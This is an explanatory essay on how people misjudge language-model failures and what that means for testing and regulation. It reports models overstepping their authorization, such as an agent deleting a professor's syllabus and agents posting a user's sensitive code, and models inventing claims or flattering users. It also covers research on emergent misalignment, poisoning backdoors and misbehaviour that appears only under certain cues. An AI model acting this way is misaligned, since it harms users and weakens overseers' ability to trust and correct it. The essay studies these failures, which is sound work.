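# How the public misjudges AI failures, and what this means for safety testing and regulation

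## How language models fail and what it means to misjudge them

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The best models now solve research problems in mathematics, but they also invent sources and miscount objects in photographs. Most people who rely on them have never trained or tested one. Yet a lawyer deciding whether to check a citation, or a legislator deciding which tests to require of developers, has to rely on some belief about how models fail. That belief can be wrong in more than one way.

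### From training text to chatbot

To build a language model, a developer first collects a huge number of documents, many of them from the internet, and has a neural network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

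That tendency comes from fine-tuning. The developer trains the base model on example answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. An assistant's manner is therefore not a separate layer added to a neutral model.

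After deployment, the model's weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

Users interact with a language model only as part of a larger product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access, connections to other software and filters for harmful content. The product's operator usually also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. If the product includes tools, some of the model's output goes to other software as commands, for instance to run a search or delete a file, and the results come back to the model as new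 text. An agent is a system that repeats this exchange many times to work towards a goal. These additions can greatly improve performance. Lin cites a genomics assistant with access to scientific databases that scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Five kinds of failure

Fabrication, commonly called hallucination, is false content that a model presents as fact. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a conversation in September 2026 between a researcher and Claude Fable 5 about the files of an experiment. The model produced accurate tables of results alongside three invented claims about the study, all in the same tone. It acknowledged that it had invented the claims only after the researcher pointed out inconsistencies.

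The rate of fabrication depends heavily on the request. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 900 questions. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the fine-tuned versions but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. These models were fairly small, and newer ones fabricate less. Under other conditions, fabrication can disappear. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models gave 5,760 replies to questions about facts that a supplied text did not contain, and none of the replies invented the missing fact.

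People are most surprised when models fail at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four near-identical versions, and a family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries, and the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 68.7%. A single human rater, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right. The number of errors the models make is less odd than which questions they get wrong.

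A change of wording can be enough to make a model fail. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions drew 11 in total. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of questions around African-language content, reports a more extreme case. With prompts in Twi, a paraphrase cut how often the small model Qwen3-8B picked a particular answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. Models are not always this fragile. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with reworded versions and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

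Researchers call flattery of the user sycophancy, which includes praising poor work and giving in when a user insists on something false. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn conversation test, recorded sycophantic failures in 27.4% of conversations with GPT-6 Astra and 49.2% with Claude Fable 5.1. Telling the models to be factual reduced these rates to 3.1% and 7.3%, but both models then did worse on a separate set of conversations that tested whether they reassured users appropriately.

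User ratings are a doubtful guide to how reliable a chatbot is, because people may like a more accurate chatbot less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), simulated users pressed GPT-5.4-mini to accept wrong answers. The model's accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% with a system prompt that put accuracy before agreement. In separate studies with about 400 real participants, people found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying.

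Agents can also act against their instructions, or well beyond them. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

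Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from documented cases of agents exceeding their authorization. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but posts the user's sensitive code on the forum in the process. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. Since every task started from a known pattern of overstepping, the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

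### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. If a user is 90% confident in each of 100 chatbot answers and 70 of them are right, the user is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A second user has learned that the chatbot is right about 70% of the time, and is 70% confident in every answer. The average is now perfect. But this user trusts the 30 wrong answers exactly as much as the 70 right ones, and so has no discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists measure it, as *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) explains, by subtracting average confidence in the wrong answers from average confidence in the right ones. Here that gives 70 − 70 = 0. (The first user scores zero as well, at 90 − 90.)

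A third user is 90% confident in 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confident in the other 50, of which 25 are right. Average confidence is again 70%, so calibration is as good as before, but discrimination is about 76 − 57 = 19 points. If there is time to check only half of the answers, the third user can check the 50 doubtful ones and catch 25 of the 30 errors. The second user has to choose at random and will catch about 15.

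News reports about error rates could turn the first user into the second. To become the third, a user needs some sign of which answers to doubt, and Claude Fable 5's invented claims carried none. Some models do hedge. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases they examined for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But they did not label the correct answers, so it is unknown whether models hedge more often when they are wrong.

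A model's calibration is separate from its users'. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that fabrication, sycophancy and several other failures are all mismatches between a model's confidence and reality. Users could still ignore the uncertainty that a well-calibrated model expresses. The "calibration gap" that experimenters have measured is the difference between readers' trust in an answer and the model's own confidence in it.

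### What a person can misjudge

People can misjudge how often a model fails, and the failure rate depends heavily on how one counts. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries. Each question had four versions, and the model answered every version correctly four times for only 63.0% of the questions (refusals account for about four points of the shortfall). An expectation of one error in eleven is therefore accurate for a single question but much too optimistic for an office process that needs sixteen correct answers in a row.

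A person can know how often models fail overall and still be wrong about which tasks they fail at. The human raters were least accurate on mathematical questions (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%), while the models were most accurate on mathematics (98%) and least accurate on pictures (83%). The two sets of questions differed, so only the order of difficulty is comparable, but users rely on that order to decide which answers to check. Anyone who expects a chatbot to share human weaknesses will double-check its arithmetic and trust its count of the objects in a picture. Researchers call the models' uneven pattern of ability the jagged frontier.

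People can also misjudge why a model fails and what would fix it. If a model invents citations because it cannot retrieve real ones, better search should help. If it invents them because training rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, the reward has to change. Naboulsi tested the second explanation and calls it possible but unproven, since a model that was simply obeying the request for sources could produce the same results. Experts do not know the answer to such questions either, and a layperson's belief counts as a misjudgment only where there is evidence against it. Beliefs about causes probably matter more for regulation than beliefs about failure rates, because a lawmaker who is wrong about the cause may require a remedy that does nothing.

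The public here means everyone who uses AI systems, is responsible for their use or makes rules about them without building or studying them. It includes private users, lawyers, managers and most legislators. Baude, for example, is an authority on constitutional law but an ordinary user of Claude. People who work in the field can also be mistaken. Lin finds informal and misleading theories of language models among researchers and policymakers as well as lay users. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discarded 115 of 251 families of supposedly simple questions after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers.

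Worry about AI needs separate treatment because it is a value judgment as well as a prediction. Two people may agree that an automated system will wrongly reject 1% of benefit claims. If only one of them lives on the benefit, they will probably worry to different degrees, and neither is mistaken. A poll answer of "very concerned" gives no probability to check against later events, so a high level of concern is not in itself a calibration error. It may rest on a bad forecast, in which case one has to examine the forecast.

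### Testing before release and supervision after it

Pre-deployment testing takes place while the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back, but it can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 conversations, yet it will occur about 100 times a day in a product that handles a million conversations daily. Test questions also differ from what people ask in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evaluation gap": performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. The report also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

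Supervision after release means watching how the system behaves in use, collecting incident reports, testing again and having the power to make or order changes. It can draw on real cases, but by then some of the harm has already happened. It also has to keep up with changes to the system, since providers go on altering system prompts, filters and tools, and often the weights too. Naveed and Fain measured a 22-point difference in accuracy that came from a system prompt alone. If an operator had removed that prompt the day after a safety test, the test result would no longer have described the product in use. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly spread their safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

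How much a supervisor can do depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can change it for all users at once or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where no one is monitoring. The tests before release are therefore the last ones that let the developer fix a problem in every copy.

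## The belief that an AI fault can be fixed like a software bug

Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025), written for readers without technical training, argues that people wrongly expect developers to patch any dangerous AI behaviour as it turns up. Kane thinks forty years of warnings from the software industry have taught the public that bugs can do serious harm and that engineers can fix them, even if the work is slow and expensive. Both lessons are sound for a payroll system or a phone, but people now apply the second one to systems like ChatGPT, where Kane considers it false.

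Kane lists five beliefs that are roughly true of ordinary software. The first is that faults come from mistakes in the code. In an AI system, Kane says, they usually come from the training data, through the combined effect of significant fractions of it and never from a single bad document. Another is that a clever engineer can find a fault by reading. But nobody can read all the training data. FineWeb, a popular training set, has about 11.25 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. Nor can anyone deduce which parts of the data produced a given mistake.

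The third belief is that a bug stays fixed. After retraining a misbehaving model, a developer knows only that it behaves on the prompts someone tested. The fourth is that a program does the same thing on every run, but a chatbot's answer can change because of a missing question mark, and companies add some randomness on purpose. The last is that engineers can build a system to a specification. Kane replies that developers know how to make a model speak English or write code, but cannot guarantee that it will never tell a user to commit a crime.

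David Manheim had already made a more general version of the argument in *AI Is Not Software* (2024). Programmers write software as instructions and test it against cases they chose in advance, whereas a language model is a huge set of numbers that no human selected. Software creates and runs the model, much as software stores and edits wedding photographs, but nobody blames bad photographs on a bug in the program. When a model misbehaves, developers usually train it further or change its prompts rather than go back to the training data and algorithm, the nearest equivalent of source code.

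Several of Manheim's readers objected to the title, arguing that the weights are data, the program that uses them is software, and most software contains both code and data. Manheim accepted another reader's comparison of an AI system to a human body, which runs on chemistry even though chemistry rarely explains why a person does something. Whether AI is called software matters less than whether the usual ways of fixing software still work on it.

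### A billing program and a tax chatbot

Suppose a shop's billing program turns a net price of €100 into a bill for €144, although the sales tax is 20%. The engineer enters the same order, gets €144 again and follows the calculation step by step. One routine adds the tax, and a later one adds it again to the total. She deletes the second step, checks that the bill is now €120 and adds the order to the tests that run before each release. She now knows that the program cannot tax any order twice, including orders nobody has tried, because only one line adds tax. She can also search the records for every customer the shop overcharged.

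Suppose a chatbot tells small traders whether they have to register for sales tax. It answers correctly when they ask in formal language but is often wrong when they call their business a side gig. The engineer has no faulty line of code to look for. She tests the chatbot on 300 versions of the question and gets 40 wrong answers, most of them to casual wordings. She could put the official rule into the system prompt, give the chatbot a tool for looking it up, or fine-tune the model on correct answers. She tries fine-tuning, then tests the chatbot on 300 new versions, and every answer is right.

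If those 300 questions are a fair sample of what traders ask, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chatbot would get all 300 right only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the sample is probably not fair, because she invented the wordings herself and traders will use others. She also has to test the chatbot on other subjects, because fine-tuning changed weights that its answers on those subjects also depend on.

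### Where faults come from

Kane is right that many faults don't come from a faulty line of code. The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

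*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned (roughly, harmful or malicious) answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

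In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect also occurs outside programming. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. The wrong answers led to broad misbehaviour in every field, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the training data could miss the more harmful examples.

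But Kane overstates how much data it takes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

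On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader cited this finding against Kane's essay. Another replied that a significant fraction need not be a large one, but that defence is weak when the fraction is 0.00016%. The experiment shows that some faults can have such small causes, but it doesn't show that everyday faults do. The researchers deliberately planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish on cue, and further training on clean text weakened a similar planted behaviour.

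Besides data, faults can come from the system prompt or, as a third reader pointed out, from the element of chance in a model's choice of words. Manheim grants that an AI product sometimes fails because of a plain software problem, such as a connection that times out. An engineer can fix that kind of problem like any other software bug.

### Whether anyone can find the cause

Kane writes that even AI developers do not understand why their systems make mistakes. That is still mostly true of a single wrong answer, like the one about registering for sales tax, but researchers have found causes for a few recurring faults.

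Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, patterns that researchers can often match to a concept. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they turned each one up or down to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the corrupted models behave better. The feature also worked as an early warning, because it was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still passed every behavioural test.

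OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up, found that the bad training also weakens certain features, and that strengthening them can restore good behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a way to prevent the damage. Bad data from four unrelated fields acted through one internal pattern, which was present before any fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the model's activity throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

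These results contradict the idea that nobody can see inside a model. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, an automatic grader could recognise it, and only a short round of fine-tuning separated the good model from the bad one. They had also written the bad data themselves, so they didn't have to search for it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search in a commercial product, after the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions. They compared training outputs with and without the creatures and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favoured outputs that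 mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The habit then spread to answers in other styles, probably helped by OpenAI's reuse of model outputs as training examples.

The investigators traced the fault to something specific, which is more than Kane's account would suggest. But it took them months, even though a word search is enough to count mentions of goblins. Wrong answers about tax are harder to count, because someone who knows the tax rules has to identify them.

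### Whether a fix lasts

OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it had the habit too. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the standing prompt of Codex, its programming tool. The tendency is still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

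Retraining changes the weights themselves and can work quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had corrupted with 6,000 pieces of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using a similar number of examples of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal even after longer retraining, and the team warns that light retraining may not fix other faults.

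Those percentages describe the questions the team asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that would bring the misbehaviour back. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, 0.1% of its answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 0.41% when they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answers like code, which resembled the insecure code in its training data. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

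Mixing the good examples in with the bad ones hid far more of the misalignment. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% with the code-format prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model always replied harmlessly to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

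One reassuring result from 2025 also depended on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and added to the standard questions a remark about preparing a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though for GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

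Kane's claim holds up well on this point. A test passed after retraining is evidence about the tested prompts and similar ones, but it may be hard to tell in advance which prompts are similar. Retraining still lowered the rate of misbehaviour, even when the cue was present, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small and artificial. A provider can also return to an earlier version of a hosted model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025, which restores the familiar behaviour and its faults.

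Kane goes too far in dismissing the expectation that AI will become more reliable over time. Newer models do make fewer errors, and one Hacker News reader said so in 2025, guessing at a tenfold improvement in two years. Newer models may also be harder to corrupt. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items, excluding items from the same field as the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, while the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001.

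Two models are weak evidence for a trend. The fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain its score. Gemma-4-31B still became markedly more deceptive (0.425 on the deception measure alone).

A falling error rate also differs from a shrinking list of bugs, because each new model comes from a new round of training, which can bring back an old fault or create a new one. A better model would probably give fewer traders wrong advice about sales tax, but some of them might be traders whom the old model had advised correctly.

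### The same question twice

Most chatbots vary their answers to exactly the same prompt, even if a developer switches off the random choice of tokens and always takes the most probable one. Kane therefore concedes too much in saying that a model technically gives the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Kane cites, explains why the answer a user gets can depend on how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds.

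The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer were typically identical for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

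Engineers can eliminate this variation by fixing the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers before this change and one after it. The change also slowed a test run from 26 seconds to 42. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, now offer a mode with repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found that in SGLang, a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed for all 11 requests in the batch by 56%. They propose recomputing and checking only the answers that have to be repeatable. They write that, as of January 2026, developers used repeatable output mostly for debugging and verification.

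Identical runs would help the tax engineer reproduce a trader's complaint, but she still could not predict what the chatbot will say to the next trader, who words the question differently, which is Kane's main worry. Repeatability also ends when the model changes, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model without changing its name. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) suggests a more useful standard, whether the variation affects anything that matters to the process. A difference in style is harmless, for example, if both replies correctly tell the trader to register.

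### Building to a specification

Kane exaggerates in saying that the best AI companies have basically one lever, which makes a model "better". OpenAI targeted a specific habit by removing a specific reward, and Naveed and Fain used a system prompt to make a model resist users who insisted on wrong answers. Developers can describe the behaviour they want, train or prompt for it, and measure how close they came, but they cannot guarantee it for every input. Training can also change behaviour they did not mean to change, as happened with the models trained on bad car advice.

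A reader of Manheim's essay argued that engineers do not need a guarantee that the model is reliable, because they routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. They measure how often each part fails, add backups and write ordinary software that takes control when the model is unsure, as in many self-driving cars. Manheim replied that this approach constrains the AI without making the AI itself controlled, and that engineers still need to treat it as a different kind of thing that fails in its own ways.

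Both are right about the tax chatbot. The engineer could have it ask only for the trader's turnover, then use a few lines of code to decide the answer by comparing that figure with the legal threshold. She could be as sure of the comparison as she is of the corrected bill, but not as sure that the chatbot would find the right figure in a rambling message about last year's sales. The method also requires a rule that someone can write as code, and people often ask chatbots questions for which no such rule exists.

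### Whether the public thinks this way

Kane offers no data on what the public believes, and says only that it would be surprising if most people knew that modern AI is built differently from ordinary software. One reader with a very basic knowledge of Python doubted that people hold most of the five beliefs. This reader wrote that many people may know that bugs come from mistakes in code, but that most of the reader's acquaintances have almost no idea how computing works. In the reader's view, a more important intuition is that humans will always be in charge because nothing more intelligent could exist.

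This disagreement rests on two people's impressions. Surveys have asked people how they think chatbots produce answers, but that doesn't show whether they think a company can repair a faulty one. If the reader is right, explaining how AI differs from software will do little for many people, because they have no theory of software to correct. They may still expect a repair simply because companies can usually repair what they sell.

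A survey could distinguish the two accounts by asking the same people whether an engineer could find and permanently remove a fault in a billing program, and then asking the same about a chatbot. Kane's account predicts that people would answer both questions confidently and similarly. If many people had no opinion about the billing program but still trusted the company to fix the chatbot, their mistake would have little to do with their beliefs about software.

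## The belief that chatbots look answers up, and the fabricated court citations

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank in Washington, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. The answers cannot settle the argument over Kane's essay, but they show which mechanism people choose when given several options. Searchlight's report dealt mostly with attitudes to AI. The education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) analyzed the answers about mechanism from the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?*

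Asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt, nearly half of the respondents (45%) chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the option Mishra counts as correct, that the chatbot uses learned patterns to guess the next words. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word-guessing and 44% the database.

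People knew more about what chatbots are for, and 86% said that they write and answer questions with text. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% said it reads huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates did do better on this question. The 33% who chose programmers' rules come closest to the view that Kane attributes to the public, that AI is ordinary software.

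About half (51%) knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the system made up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind, while 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but the gap is too small to mean much in a survey with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The question also tests vocabulary, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may never have heard the term.

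### How much the answers prove

Some of the answers must be guesses. Suppose nobody believes a person types every reply, and the 6% who chose this option were picking at random. Random picking would then have added about 6 points to each of the four options. That would leave about 39% who believed the database answer, 22% who believed the word-guessing answer and 15% who believed the script answer. The true number of guesses is probably higher, because people who guess tend to avoid an absurd option.

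A multiple-choice question can also create a belief on the spot. Someone who has never wondered how a chatbot works will pick whatever sounds familiar, and everyone has used a database. Open questions avoid this problem. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. They sorted the replies into 20 main metaphors, including the library, the search engine and the "synthesizer". The last of these covered replies such as a chef combining ingredients. So some people do think of retrieval without being offered it as an answer. But the researchers told participants that accuracy did not matter, and people can compare AI to a library without believing that it works like one.

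The belief that chatbots look things up is also partly right, since many now search the web before answering. In a Pew Research Center survey (*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries at the top*, 2026), 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. In an Ipsos survey (2026), 80% of AI users had used it to look up information or get recommendations. Respondents who chose the database may have been describing this use. Lin also cites a test in which adding search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%.

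Even with search, the model writes a new text instead of copying out an exact answer, and that text may not match what the search found. This difference from a database matters most when there is nothing to find, because a database then returns no result, while the model may still write an answer.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what language models do in that situation. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asked which of several holdings (a court's rulings on a point of law) the passage cites the case for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with one from a different case and let the models answer "none". The six models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. They were mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

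There is little evidence for Mishra's plausible suspicion that people who picture a database trust the answers too much. In a Verasight poll, *How people are using AI while trust lags*, 51% said they could trust AI to give correct information only some of the time, and another 12% said never, so many people who picture a database must doubt what is in it. In the Searchlight survey itself, 51% knew what a hallucination is but only 28% chose word-guessing, so at least 23% knew about fabrication without choosing the right mechanism. A wrong picture of how chatbots work also need not lead to wrong answers. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that people learned as much about politics from conversational AI as from searching the internet themselves.

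### Lin's six misconceptions

Mishra counts "it guesses the next word" as the correct answer, but that answer can also mislead people. It is true of a model's training, yet Lin lists "just autocomplete" as the first of six misconceptions about language models. Each contains some truth and leads to a typical mistake.

| Misconception | What is true in it | The mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next token | Ignoring what a model can do with tools |
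| A model gives the average of the internet | Training favours common patterns in text | Thinking that bland answers are inevitable, when they often come from product settings |
| A model only repeats its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Treating every answer as copied text |
| A chatbot remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but the product may store conversations | Misjudging where private information ends up |
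| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Expecting to find a neutral model underneath |
| A model thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Treating a model as a person, or dismissing its abilities |

The 45% who chose the database are closest to the third misconception, that the model is a giant lookup table. Lin attributes it to people confusing three places that can hold information: the weights, the text of the current conversation, and outside stores such as websites and saved chats. Only the outside stores work anything like a database.

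Lin argues that slogans dismissing AI models do as much damage as slogans that make them sound human. Someone who thinks of a model as a parrot will underestimate the harm it can do through unreliability, mass use and misuse, while someone who thinks of it as a person may start debating its rights too early.

Lin examined the rules of the publisher SAGE and two American psychology associations, and found both kinds of slogan in official policies. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) warn authors that some models lack information from after a certain date, which overlooks products that search the web. Both sets of submission rules also make the sweeping claim that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

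Lin's reading is sometimes too strict. The APS warning that models can write things that are "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" is true, and Lin objects only to the view of AI that the warning encourages. The article also gives no evidence that this wording has caused an author or editor to make a mistake. It does cite a study that found AI-assisted writing kept rising and was about as common at journals with an AI policy as at those without one.

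### Mata v. Avianca

The clearest example of someone acting on the lookup belief comes from a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata's lawyers had to answer a motion to dismiss his case in a federal court in New York. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had only limited access to federal cases through his firm's research subscription, so he used ChatGPT. The resulting brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and contained invented quotations.

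Schwartz later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He thought it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". When he could not find one of the decisions elsewhere, he concluded that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere". Someone who thinks ChatGPT looks cases up in a database can explain away a failed search like this, because other databases may not include the case.

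Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT looked answers up does not explain everything that followed. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, he and his colleague Peter LoDuca stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He based his finding of bad faith on what the lawyers did after the first doubts arose, including making false statements to the court. Schwartz also described his beliefs at a hearing on whether to punish him, where ignorance was his best available defence.

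Castel wrote in the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not inherently improper. Existing rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

Mata's case was the first to become widely known, but a Western Australian court had already found in May 2023 that a man representing himself cited fictitious authorities, possibly with the help of ChatGPT.

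### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions from around the world. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented content, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 149 entries in early June 2025 and 690 by 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Demir counted 2,203 on 19 October.

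Charlotin added just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026. The pace stayed roughly steady during 2026, at 5.0 a day up to May and 4.8 after that. This may reflect how quickly one person can find and record decisions as much as what happens in court.

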